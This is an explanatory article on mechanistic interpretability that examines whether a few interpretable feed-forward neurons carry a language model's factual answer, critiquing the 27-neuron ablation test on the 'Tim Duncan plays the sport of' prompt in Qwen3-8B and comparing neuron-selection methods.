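# Whether a few interpretable neurons carry a language model's correct factual answer

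## How a model writes its answer and what removing a neuron does

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", a model that learned the relevant fact in training puts most of its probability for the next token on "basketball". The fact is somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what each part of a trained network computes) have spent years trying to find where in the weights such facts are stored.

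Even fairly small language models have many neurons. The five examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have two to four billion weights and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. It is therefore surprising that when Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, removed just 27 neurons whose output weights point to the right answer, accuracy on the Duncan prompt fell to 3.2 percent. When they removed 27 other high-ranking neurons instead, accuracy was 59.4 percent. Whether the first 27 neurons hold the fact depends on what removing a neuron does to the rest of the computation, and on what "hold" means.

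### From the prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by replacing every token of the prompt with a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from the hundreds in small models to the tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on top, so that after layer $l$ the vector at a given position is

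$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

where $A^l$ is the attention output and $F^l$ the feed-forward output. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer passes to a later one travels through it.

The model has to produce the answer at the last token, "of". In these models, a position receives no information from the tokens after it, so the stream at "Duncan" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays the sport of" or "was born in". The choice between a sport and a birthplace therefore has to happen at a later position. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) makes this point about Mozart's mother and father, and splits the recall of a single fact into four stages. Feed-forward neurons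 at the name add features of the person, and attention extracts some of these. At the later positions, feed-forward neurons build on the extracted features, and then attention and feed-forward neurons together bring out the attribute that the prompt asks for. Even for a one-step fact, a failure at any of these stages might lose the answer.

At the last position the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $e_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score (a logit) for each token, $s_w = e_w \cdot h$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

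$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(s_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(s_u)}$$

Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, since adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Because $h$ is a sum, the score of "basketball" is also a sum, with a term for each component that added to the stream at this position.

Real models, however, rescale the final vector before they unembed it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) show in *The Hydra Effect* that the scores stay additive if one holds this factor at its value from the original run. The worked example below ignores the rescaling.

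### What one neuron adds

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer has input weights $a_k$ and output weights $v_k$. The model takes the inner product of the input weights with the current stream and passes it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The resulting number is the neuron's activation, and the layer's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each multiplied by its activation:

$$m_k = \sigma\big(a_k \cdot (h^{l-1} + A^{l})\big), \qquad F^{l} = \sum_k m_k v_k$$

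This notation is lightly adapted from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They also use "neuron" for similar units inside attention heads, but "neuron" on its own means the feed-forward kind. A neuron's output weights are the same for every prompt and only its activation varies, so it can only add more or less of one fixed vector.

That is why it makes sense to label a neuron. Multiplying $v_k$ by the unembedding matrix gives one number per token, and sorting these numbers shows which tokens the neuron raises most when it fires. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this ranking to interpret feed-forward layers. The operation is usually called vocabulary projection. Sometimes the top tokens are clearly related. *Interpreting Arithmetic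 Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) reports a neuron in the model Llama-7B whose top tokens include "8", "eight", "VIII", "huit", "acht" and "otto". The target token is the token that begins the correct answer. In these tests, a neuron counts as interpretable if its top tokens include the target token or plainly related words.

The label comes from the weights alone, so it doesn't show whether the neuron fires on the Duncan prompt. It also leaves out part of what a neuron does when it fires. A neuron's output reaches the final scores directly, through the sum that goes to the unembedding matrix, and indirectly, by changing the input to later layers and therefore what they compute. McGrath and colleagues use causal inference to define these effects. The direct effect is the change in the output when one alters a unit and holds everything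 else at its original value. The indirect effect is the change that arrives through later units while the unit itself keeps its normal value. The total effect is the change when one alters the unit and lets everything downstream respond. Vocabulary projection, scaled by the activation, captures the direct effect. Removing the neuron and running the rest of the model measures the total effect, which can differ from the direct effect because later layers can amplify a change or compensate for it. A neuron at "Duncan" cannot have a direct effect on the answer, because its output has to pass through attention to reach the last position.

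The two routes give two kinds of neuron, value neurons and query neurons, though some neurons are both. A value neuron directly makes the target token more likely. A query neuron comes earlier and activates value neurons, so its output weights need not resemble "basketball". Its effect on a value neuron depends on the inner product between its output and the value neuron's input weights $a_k$. A large positive product raises the value neuron's activation. Yu and Ananiadou's 2023 paper ranks query neurons by this product.

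### A worked example of the importance score

To rank value neurons, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) compare the log probability of the target token $w$ before and after the neuron's contribution. Write $v$ for that contribution (activation included) and $x$ for the stream just before it arrives, which for a feed-forward neuron means $h^{l-1} + A^l$. Then

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

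Both probabilities come from multiplying the intermediate stream by the unembedding matrix as though the model ended there. This doesn't require running the model a second time, so it takes little enough compute to do for hundreds of thousands of neurons. However, it leaves out whatever later layers would have done.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that at some layer the stream gives "basketball" a score of 2 and "tennis" and "football" a score of 1 each. The probability of "basketball" is $e^2 / (e^2 + 2e)$, or 0.58. Here is what three different neurons would do to it:

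| The neuron's contribution | Scores afterwards (basketball, tennis, football) | Probability of "basketball" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to "basketball" | 4, 1, 1 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Adds 2 to every token | 4, 3, 3 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Subtracts 2 from "tennis" and "football" | 2, −1, −1 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

The neuron that adds 2 to every token's score doesn't change the model's probabilities, however large its output. The neuron that lowers the two rivals' scores is as useful as the one that raises the score of "basketball". With only three tokens, "basketball" would still top its projection, at 0 against −2 for the rivals. But real vocabularies often have more than 30,000 tokens, and "basketball" would then be tied with every other token the neuron leaves alone, so the neuron's list of top tokens would show no connection to the answer. A neuron can therefore have a high importance score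 because of its direct effect and still fail the test for interpretability.

A neuron's importance also depends on the scores already in the stream when its output is added. If those scores are 0, 1 and 1, with "basketball" first, a neuron that adds 2 to "basketball" has an importance of 1.31. Its importance falls to 0.46 if the scores are 2, 1 and 1, and to 0.08 if they are 4, 1 and 1, because the answer is already nearly certain. Yu and Ananiadou wanted a measure whose values roughly add up across neurons. The logarithm helps with that, but the approximation gets worse near certainty. Starting from 2, 1 and 1, two such neurons each have an importance of 0.46 on their own, but together they raise the log probability by 0.54, not 0.91.

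The margin avoids this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines it as the score of the correct token minus the score of a named rival. In the example, the margin over "tennis" starts at 1, and each neuron that adds 2 to the score of "basketball" also adds 2 to the margin, regardless of the order. The drawback is that one has to choose the rival, and a margin over "tennis" does not show whether a removal makes the model answer "golf".

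### Zero, mean, resampling, patching

Ablation removes a neuron's contribution without changing the weights of the other neurons. The experimenter runs the model as usual but replaces the chosen neuron's activation with another value when the computation reaches that neuron. The choice of value strongly affects the result.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a collection of prompts, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on a different prompt. In patching, the experimenter chooses a specific source prompt and copies the activation from it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the source prompt determines what the test detects. Patching from "Roger Federer plays the sport of" would detect neurons whose activation depends on the athlete. Patching from "Tim Duncan was born in"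 would detect neurons whose activation depends on which attribute the prompt asks for. In either test, a neuron with the same activation on the source prompt as on the original prompt would show no effect.

Different ways of ablating the same neuron can give very different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on the Duncan prompt and adds 1 to the score of "basketball" for each unit of activation. With the neuron on, "basketball" scores 4 and the other two answers score 1 each, so "basketball" has probability 0.91. Zero ablation lowers that to 0.58. If the neuron is about equally active on every sports question, with an average of 1.9, mean ablation over sports questions leaves the probability at 0.90. If the average is instead taken over ordinary English text, where the neuron is mostly inactive and averages 0.1, mean ablation lowers the probability to 0.60, close to the result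 of zero ablation.

These figures are all correct. The model relies on the neuron being on, but the neuron would have been on for any athlete, so its activation carries almost no information about Duncan. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, whereas mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. A large drop under zero ablation therefore does not by itself show that a neuron carries a particular fact. The natural check is a content-matched control, which replaces the same neurons' activations with those from similar questions. If the model still gives the same answer, the neurons carried little information specific to the original question.

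### Four claims about "a few neurons"

Saying that a few neurons carry the answer can mean that they are necessary for it, that they are sufficient for it, that they are specific to this fact, or that no other set of neurons has these properties. A single ablation can support one of these claims without settling the others.

A set is necessary if the model loses the answer without it. Since taking out any large enough group of neurons does some damage, Li and Subramani measure necessity against a random group of the same size and type:

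$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{chosen set removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of a batch of questions correctly when intact, 85 percent with a random group of neurons removed, and 10 percent with the chosen group removed. The necessity is then 0.83.

To test whether neurons are sufficient, researchers start from a run in which the model does not give the answer, such as the Federer prompt, restore only the chosen neurons to the activations they had on the Duncan prompt, and check whether "basketball" comes back. Necessary and sufficient sets can differ, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If two neurons can each produce the answer alone (an OR gate), removing either one does nothing, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one is enough. If the answer needs both (an AND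 gate), removing either one destroys it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same distinction in an idealised model and finds that, without further assumptions, neither quantity bounds the other.

Sufficiency is also weak evidence that a neuron stores a fact, because a late neuron's activation already reflects the computation before it. Suppose a value neuron in a late layer fires because earlier layers recognised the name, retrieved the man's profession and matched it to the question. Copying that activation into another run may well produce "basketball", even though the earlier layers connected Duncan to basketball and the neuron only helped output the answer.

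To test whether a set of neurons is specific, researchers check what else breaks when they remove it. Li and Subramani do this for whole tasks. They compare the drop in accuracy on a task when they remove its own set with the average drop on that task when they remove the sets for other tasks. A gap near zero means that a task's own set matters no more to it than other tasks' sets do. A single fact needs a finer comparison. If removing a set ruins the answer for Duncan but not for Federer, that shows some specificity, but the set could still be one that helps produce the word "basketball" for any player. Running the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of" is a better test. If that fails too, the neurons carry a word or topic that many facts share, and whatever links it to Duncan in particular may be somewhere else. This seems to be the distinction people most often miss when they move from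 "removing these neurons breaks the answer" to "these neurons store the fact".

Yavuz points out that successfully removing a group of neurons shows that the group matters, but not how much of it is needed or whether other groups would work as well. He calls a set minimal if removing it produces the effect and removing any smaller part of it does not, and then looks for pairs of minimal sets with no neuron in common. If "basketball" leads its rival by 3 points and ten neurons each contribute 1 point to that lead, removing any four of them puts the rival ahead. Four neurons can be chosen from ten in 210 ways, so 210 different groups would each pass as the small set that carries the answer. A random control would not reveal this, because four neurons drawn from several hundred thousand would almost never include any of the ten. Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Everything,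 Everywhere, All at Once*, that the usual criteria in mechanistic interpretability do not guarantee a unique explanation of a behaviour.

### Sparse, distributed and superposed storage

The four claims raise a general question about how networks represent things. Storage is sparse if a few units hold a fact and distributed if it takes the joint pattern of many. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an older example about coloured shapes to explain that "distributed" covers two arrangements, compositional and dense codes. A fully local code has a neuron for every combination, such as one for red circles. A compositional code has one neuron for red and another for circles, and represents a red circle by activating both. A dense code represents sixteen coloured shapes with four neurons, just as four binary digits can number sixteen things, so no single neuron stands for any colour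 or shape. The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as having more features than dimensions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. In superposition, features lie along directions that are almost at right angles, so an active feature looks a little like several others being slightly active. Networks can tolerate this interference when few features are active at once. A neuron in such a code is typically polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

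In a local code, one neuron would fire only for the fact that Tim Duncan plays basketball, and removing it would delete only that fact. Under composition, the answer might come from separate neurons for athletes, tall Americans and the NBA, and removing one of these would also harm many other facts that rely on the same property. Under superposition, the fact is a direction across many neurons, each of which also serves unrelated facts. Removing one of them would usually make the model slightly worse on the Duncan prompt and on many others.

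## The 27-neuron test in Qwen3-8B

The 27-neuron result comes from a paper on knowledge editing, which means changing a few of a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. This takes far less compute than retraining the model. The usual approach is to find the weights that seem responsible for a fact and rewrite them, but it often fails on multi-hop questions, which chain several facts together. For example, after an edit changes the sport a model associates with an athlete, the model often fails to update its answer to "Which country does his sport come from?"

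Yang and colleagues think the problem is that earlier methods edit only value neurons. They propose that the intermediate item in the chain (here the sport) acts through query neurons, which activate the value neurons for the next step. Their method, ACE, therefore edits the most important layers for both kinds of neuron. With ACE, Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Alibaba, correctly answered an average of 58.2 percent of a filtered set of multi-hop questions, compared with 20.8 percent with PMET, the editing method ACE builds on. For GPT-J, an older model with six billion weights, the figures were 46.5 and 37.0 percent. The 27-neuron test is a short case study near the end of the paper.

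### The two removals

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, about 442,000 in all. For the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", Yang and colleagues scored value neurons with Yu and Ananiadou's importance score and projected their output weights onto the vocabulary. They list four neurons as examples:

| Neuron | Importance | Some of its top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, number 5709 | 1.15 | basketball, baskets, Basket, Baskets, ball |
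| Layer 27, number 4542 | 0.47 | fire, licer, phu, shutdown |
| Layer 29, number 7550 | 0.44 | information, INFORMATION, informação |
| Layer 28, number 8055 | 0.19 | school, sniff, originals, baseball, balls |

They then chose 27 neurons whose projected tokens included "basketball", removed them, and sampled the model's answer 1,000 times, of which 3.2 percent were correct. In a second run, they removed 27 neurons with high importance scores but no readable connection to the answer, and 59.4 percent were correct.

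Yang and colleagues conclude that producing the correct token depends on "a sparse set of highly specialized, interpretable neurons", while the reasoning before that point passes through numerous neurons across the network. The claim about a sparse set therefore covers only the last step, in which the model outputs the word. In their introduction, they go further and cite the drop to 3.2 percent as evidence of the coordination that multi-hop reasoning requires. But the Duncan prompt, which they call single-hop, asks for one fact, so it can't show how a model handles intermediate steps.

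### Larger removals in the same paper

Two other experiments cover many more questions. In the first, Yang and colleagues sorted single-hop questions by type (nationality, continent, capital, language and so on) and zeroed the top 1 percent of neurons for a type. Accuracy on questions of that type fell by more than 90 percent in both models. Zeroing a random 1 percent lowered it by 9.5 percent in GPT-J and 8.2 percent in Qwen3-8B.

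The difference is large and holds across more than one prompt, but random neurons are a weak comparison because most neurons contribute almost nothing to any given question. It is also unclear whether the neurons removed were one percent of all those in Qwen3-8B (about 4,400) or one percent of those in its most important layer (about 120). And if removing one set of neurons ruins nearly all the questions about capitals, those neurons are doing something that the questions have in common. They might help to recognise that the prompt asks for a capital, or make city names in general more likely. This is some evidence for specialised neurons, but against the idea that each of them holds one fact.

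In the second experiment, on two-hop questions in GPT-J, Yang and colleagues removed the top 100 query neurons from layer 16 and from layer 18, which lowered performance by 46.2 and 61.9 percent respectively. The number of active value neurons in layers 17 to 19 fell from 77 to 17. Query neurons are mostly unreadable. For example, the top tokens of one in layer 15 of Qwen3-8B include "LESS", "retaliate" and "Himself". Removing neurons with no visible connection to the answer can therefore lower performance a lot when they are upstream of neurons that have one.

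This makes it harder to conclude from the figure of 59.4 percent that unreadable neurons matter less. A query neuron can have a large effect on the answer but a low importance score, so a control group chosen by importance would leave out many of the unreadable neurons that matter most.

The same experiment limits a result that Yang and colleagues prove in an appendix. They show that neurons' contributions to a token's score are strictly additive, with no interactions between them. The proof treats every neuron's activation as given. That is fine for direct effects, but query neurons work precisely by changing other neurons' activations, and removing 100 of them silenced 60 value neurons. Adding up the scores of a group therefore doesn't tell one what will happen when the group is gone. (In fairness, they chose an additive score partly because PMET makes linear changes to the weights, so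 for editing it is a natural choice.)

The editing results are limited evidence about where Qwen3-8B stores facts. When ACE skipped the model's two most important value layers, average accuracy after editing fell from 58.2 to 34.7 percent, and when it skipped the three most important query layers, accuracy fell to 45.3 percent. These layers are good places to write a new answer, but an editor might be able to install one in a layer that never held the old answer, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream can reach the output. The locations are also uncertain, since Yang and colleagues place GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18 in their analysis and at 3 to 8 in their list of settings.

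### One prompt, sampled 1,000 times

Within each condition, the prompt and weights stay the same, so the 1,000 samples are draws from a single distribution. They estimate a single number, the probability that the model answers "basketball". If only the first token counts, one could read that number directly from the softmax without sampling.

The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points for the 3.2 percent figure and 1.6 points for the 59.4 percent figure, so sampling error can't explain the difference. But the test used only one prompt, which gives a sample size of one for a claim about how Qwen3-8B produces factual answers. The choice of prompt might explain a fair amount of the difference. On "Roger Federer plays the sport of", the two groups might have come out at 40 and 60 percent, or in the opposite order.

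Yang and colleagues don't report the two groups' importance scores or how often the intact model answers this prompt correctly. They also don't say how far down a neuron's token list they looked for "basketball". Qwen3-8B's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and many more neurons will have the word among their top 1,000 tokens than among their top ten. So the 27 might be all of the model's "basketball" neurons or a selection from a much larger number.

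They also don't specify how they removed the 27 neurons. They used zero ablation in the 1 percent experiment and may well have used it here. If so, the drop may come from removing activity that is the same on every sports question. In the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found that zeroing twelve neurons hurt the answer, but giving them their values from other questions did not.

An appendix on the robustness of the attribution deals with whole layers, so it doesn't fill these gaps. Yang and colleagues show that a layer's importance hardly changes over repeated runs (the score of feed-forward layer 27 in Qwen3-8B stays between 137.4 and 138). They also rank GPT-J's nine most important attention and feed-forward layers for each question type, using prompts with several worked examples, one example or none, and find that only a few layers change places. These results are useful for deciding which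 layers to edit. But neither check involves the 27 neurons, and a layer could keep its rank even if different neurons within it accounted for its importance.

The paper also doesn't report what the model answered in the other 96.8 percent of samples. Those answers would be easy to check, and they would show whether the model had lost the right sport, as it would have if it answered "tennis", or had only worded it differently, such as "hoops", or "professional basketball" if only the first token counted.

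### How much damage each group did

The two removals are easier to compare if we convert the accuracies to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Like the margin, log-odds don't understate a contribution when the answer is already likely. An accuracy of 3.2 percent is −3.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and 59.4 percent is 0.4, so the two conditions are 3.8 nats apart.

How much damage each group did on its own depends on the model's starting point, which Yang and colleagues don't give. The following table only illustrates what four possible starting points would imply, assuming plain sampling of the answer token from the model's probabilities.

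| Accuracy with nothing removed | Loss from removing the readable 27 (nats) | Loss from removing the unreadable 27 (nats) | Ratio of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 0.02 | about 150 |

If the intact model was right 60 percent of the time, removing the unreadable neurons had essentially no effect and did far less damage than removing the readable ones. If it was right 99 percent of the time, removing the unreadable neurons did about half as much damage as removing the readable ones, and the contrast between 3.2 and 59.4 percent comes mostly from the percentage scale.

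A starting figure of around 95 percent seems plausible for such an easy question. Qwen3-8B answered more than 99 percent of the filtered multi-hop questions before any editing, but those prompts included worked examples. The Duncan prompt is only a sentence fragment, which the model could continue in other ways, and that would lower the starting figure.

Sampling settings also matter. Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, dividing every score by the temperature before applying the softmax, which makes likely answers likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, with one serious rival to "basketball", the 3.8 nats would correspond to a difference of 1.9 in the model's own scores. In that simple case, the ratios in the table would stay the same because both losses would halve.

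### Whether the groups were equally important

The comparison is meant to vary readability while holding importance fixed, so the two groups need similar importance scores. Yang and colleagues describe the second group's scores as high but never say they equal the first group's, and the details they report suggest that the scores differ.

In Yang and colleagues' list of four neurons, the one for "basketball" scores 1.15, and the two highest-scoring unreadable ones score 0.47 and 0.44. The neurons scoring 1.15 and 0.44 are both in layer 29 and add to the same stream at the same position on the same pass, so their scores are directly comparable. On its own, the first would multiply the probability of "basketball" by 3.2, and the second by 1.6. Yang and colleagues also say that the highest-scoring neurons correspond strongly to meaningful tokens, while those in less critical places mostly don't.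 If that is true in general, a group of 27 unreadable neurons would have to come from further down the ranking.

The score of 1.15 is 2.4 and 2.6 times the other two scores. With a starting accuracy of 95 percent, the readable group did 2.5 times as much damage as the unreadable one. So if the groups as a whole differed in importance as much as these few neurons do, importance alone could explain the entire gap in damage.

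That agreement is weak evidence. The four neurons are a small and perhaps untypical part of the 54, and the ratio changes with the starting accuracy. The scores are also changes in log probability at an intermediate layer, whereas the losses are changes in log-odds at the end of the model. Even the scale is a little uncertain, because the total feed-forward importance listed for the word "of" is 0.85, less than the 1.15 of a single neuron. This could happen if other neurons lower the answer's probability, or the two tables might use different scales. But the calculation shows that the published figures are compatible both with readability adding nothing beyond importance and with it adding nearly everything.

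A better control would pair each readable neuron with an unreadable one of about the same score, or add unreadable neurons to the second group until the total scores match. Drawing many such groups would also help, because the 59.4 percent figure comes from one set of 27 neurons and might vary a lot from set to set.

### Choosing neurons that name the answer

Suppose somebody did match the scores, and the readable neurons still did more damage. The result would still be partly built into the selection. Yang and colleagues derive an approximation for the importance of a neuron with a small effect. Slightly rearranged, it is

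$$\text{Imp} \approx \big(1 - p(w)\big)\,\big(\Delta s_w - \overline{\Delta s}\big)$$

Here $\Delta s_w$ is how much the neuron raises the score of the target token $w$, and $\overline{\Delta s}$ is the average amount it raises the scores of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron can get a high importance score by raising the score of "basketball" or by lowering the scores of other tokens.

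The two cases differ in readability. A neuron with "basketball" among its top tokens raises that token's score when it is active. The experimenter then removes 27 such neurons and measures how often the model answers "basketball". The drop is expected, since the neurons were chosen for their connection to the same token that the test measures. Selecting neurons with "tennis" among their top tokens would presumably find neurons that matter for "tennis" for the same reason.

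The control group has the opposite bias, because the rule excludes neurons that strongly promote "basketball". The remaining neurons probably got their scores largely by lowering competing tokens. Removing them should matter less than their scores imply, because the score ignores later layers, and the tokens competing at layer 27 may not be the ones competing at layer 36. Yang and colleagues list the leading tokens at the word "of" as "basketball", "NBA", "balls", "ball" and "Olympia". A neuron that lowers "balls" would score well at that point. But "plays the sport of balls" is odd English, so later layers might rule it out anyway, in which case the model can do without the neuron. A neuron that raises "basketball" is harder to replace in this way, since it helps against every competing token at once.

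The label of an unreadable neuron can also be misleading. In Qwen3 models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms and can be negative. A negative activation lowers the logits of the tokens at the top of the neuron's list and raises those at the bottom. The neuron whose top tokens are all forms of "information" has an importance of 0.44 for "basketball", possibly because it fired negatively and lowered the logits for "information". A control group of "unreadable" neurons could even include some that have "basketball" at the bottom of their lists and fire negatively. These neurons would raise the logit for "basketball" without being labeled as basketball neurons.

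The test still shows, at least for this prompt, that 27 neurons supply enough of the total push towards "basketball" for the answer to collapse without them. The rule guarantees that the chosen neurons push towards "basketball" when active, but it doesn't guarantee this result.

### Losing a word or losing a fact

The "basketball" neuron in layer 29 has "baskets", "Basket" and "-BASKET" among its top tokens, so it looks like a neuron for a word, or even part of a word. Because its output weights are fixed, any specific connection to Duncan must lie in what makes it fire.

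So the removal might have erased the model's association between Duncan and basketball, or only its ability to output "basketball" in answer to any question. Either would explain the drop to 3.2 percent.

Some evidence for the second reading comes from prompts of exactly this form. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how a smaller model, Pythia-2.8b, completes prompts such as "Fact: Kobe Bryant plays the sport of". They split each candidate answer's score into the direct contributions of individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) and of the feed-forward layers. At the last position, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of many sports together, without favouring the correct one. They raised some sports more than others, but by much the same amounts whichever athlete the prompt named.

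Attention supplied the information that singled out basketball. One head in layer 22 read from the athlete's name and extracted basketball but no other sport. Heads of this kind act even when the question is about something else, so they still push the model towards "basketball" on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read from the words "plays the sport of" and raised sports in general. No single component reliably produced the right answer, but their contributions all overlapped on it.

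If Qwen3-8B works like this, the 27 neurons may mostly help make sports words in general more likely, and removing them would leave the contributions that identify Duncan's sport intact. The finding may not apply to these neurons, because Chughtai and colleagues looked at the sum over all feed-forward neurons and expected individual neurons to be more specific than the sum. They also measured only direct effects, in a much weaker model than Qwen3-8B. But their result shows that the feed-forward contribution at the last position can be large and helpful without containing any information about the person in the question.

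Their toy example shows how removing a component can destroy an answer that the component did not contain. A model must decide whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 gets 0.5 points, so the model answers yes. Without the circuit for even numbers, 12 gets −0.5 points, so the model answers no. The model needs that circuit to answer correctly, but the circuit only detects whether a number is even, not whether it is divisible by 6.

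Yang and colleagues' scores for each word of the prompt support the same conclusion. The feed-forward importance is 0.0014 at "Duncan", against 0.99 at "plays" and 0.85 at "of". In the usual account of factual recall, however, feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about a person at that person's name. They score near zero there because what they add reaches the answer only through later layers. A search that ranks neurons by their direct effect on the answer will therefore miss this stage, even if it contains the whole association between Duncan and basketball.

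A multilingual model can have a fact available and still fail to produce the right word for it. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. They unembedded the residual stream after each layer and found that when the model answers correctly in another language, the English answer usually comes first. It leads by about layer 21, and feed-forward layers 22 to 27 then do most of the conversion into the language of the prompt. In 21.7 percent of the wrong answers, the correct English word emerged at this middle stage, but the correct word in the other language never took the lead.

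Lu and colleagues then took a vector that represents the difference between translating a word and recalling a fact, and added it to the stream at layer 21. When the model had found the right English answer, it now gave the right final answer 67.7 percent of the time, up from 39.6 percent. The vector was the same for every fact and every language, so it can't have supplied the missing facts. The model already had them but failed to put them into words. Removing 27 neurons from a late stage of Qwen3-8B could cause the same kind of failure.

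Yang and colleagues extended the Duncan prompt to ask which country his sport originates from, and compared the edited model with and without the edits to its deep value layers. Without those edits, the importance at the final word fell by about 40 percent, and the leading tokens changed from "USA" and "America" to "country" and "many". But "basketball" still led at the earlier words "plays" and "of". They conclude that the chain of reasoning survives up to its last step, which seems right. By the same logic, a model that can't output "basketball" after losing some late neurons may still have all the earlier steps intact.

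### The case for their reading, and how to test it

The result is still worth taking seriously. If the intact model was right 95 percent of the time, removing 27 of its 442,000 neurons took the odds on "basketball" from 19 to 1 in favour to 30 to 1 against. If the direct contribution to the answer were spread thinly over thousands of neurons, removing any 27 of them would not have such an effect. Later layers sometimes compensate for a loss of this kind, but here they evidently did not compensate enough, even though every attention head and all the other neurons were still in place. Anyone who wanted to monitor or suppress a particular output would also need to know about this concentration, regardless of where the fact is stored.

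Yang and colleagues are probably right about the narrow claim in their appendix, that a small set of neurons with readable outputs was necessary for producing the word on this prompt. The circularity doesn't count against that claim, because the claim is about the word. Only the further inference that these neurons store the fact lacks support.

Some further questions, asked with the same 27 neurons removed, could separate the two possibilities:

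| Question | If the model lost the word "basketball" | If it lost the link between Duncan and his sport |
|---|---|---|
| "James Naismith invented the sport of" | Fails | Still answers |
| "Does Tim Duncan play (A) tennis or (B) basketball? Answer:" | Still answers "B" | Guesses |
| The Duncan question in Japanese | May still answer | Fails |

The first question has the same answer but is not about Duncan. The second is about the same fact but needs only a letter as its answer, so producing it should no longer require the neurons that push towards "basketball". Ideally one would ask dozens of each kind and record both the accuracy and the margin between the right answer and its main rival.

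The Japanese question is informative only if the model gets it right. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024), which compared recall in ten languages, concludes that a model's representations of the subject and the relation are shared between languages, but that how it extracts the answer depends on the language. That suggests a Japanese answer would rely on partly different late neurons and might stay correct. But if Qwen3-8B resembles the model that Lu and colleagues tested, the Japanese answer passes through an English stage. Removing neurons that write "basketball" could disrupt that stage and make the Japanese answer wrong even if the link to Duncan was intact.

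One can also vary the name used for Duncan. A neuron that responds to him should also respond to his nickname, "the Big Fundamental", and to a misspelling of his name. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) includes a similar check on early-layer neurons that respond to particular people and places. For the 27 neurons, the check would be most useful if it also included other athletes. If their activations are about the same for Duncan, his nickname and LeBron James, but drop for Federer, the neurons track the sport. If the activations are about the same for Federer too, the neurons only add a constant push towards "basketball" on any question about sport.

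## Choosing neurons by their top tokens or by their effect

The 27 neurons in Qwen3-8B passed two filters, a high importance score and a projection with the answer among its top tokens. To see which filter matters, we have to apply them separately, as Yu and Ananiadou roughly did in the 2023 paper that introduced the importance score (revised in 2024). They used GPT2-large and Llama-7B, which are weak by current standards, but their comparison is still useful because it tests eight ways of choosing neurons on the same questions.

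### Eight ways to choose ten neurons

The questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and their answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Yu and Ananiadou kept the questions where the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens and ranked above every other word of the same kind. That left 1,350 prompts for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. For each prompt, they used each method to choose ten feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero and ran the model again.

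| How they chose the ten neurons | Answer's probability, GPT2-large | Answer's probability, Llama-7B | Loss of log probability, Llama-7B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 7.1% | 21.5% | – |
| Length of the output weights | 7.1% | 21.3% | 0.01 |
| Size of the activation | 8.6% | 22.9% | 0.11 |
| Activation times length | 8.1% | 22.6% | 0.15 |
| Target token's rank in the projection | 5.8% | 18.1% | 0.25 |
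| The same rank, weighted by activation | 4.0% | 13.0% | 0.82 |
| Probability of the target from the neuron's output alone | 3.6% | 10.8% | 1.11 |
| Rise in the target's probability | 3.7% | 10.0% | 1.33 |
| Importance score (rise in log probability) | 3.4% | 9.2% | 1.67 |

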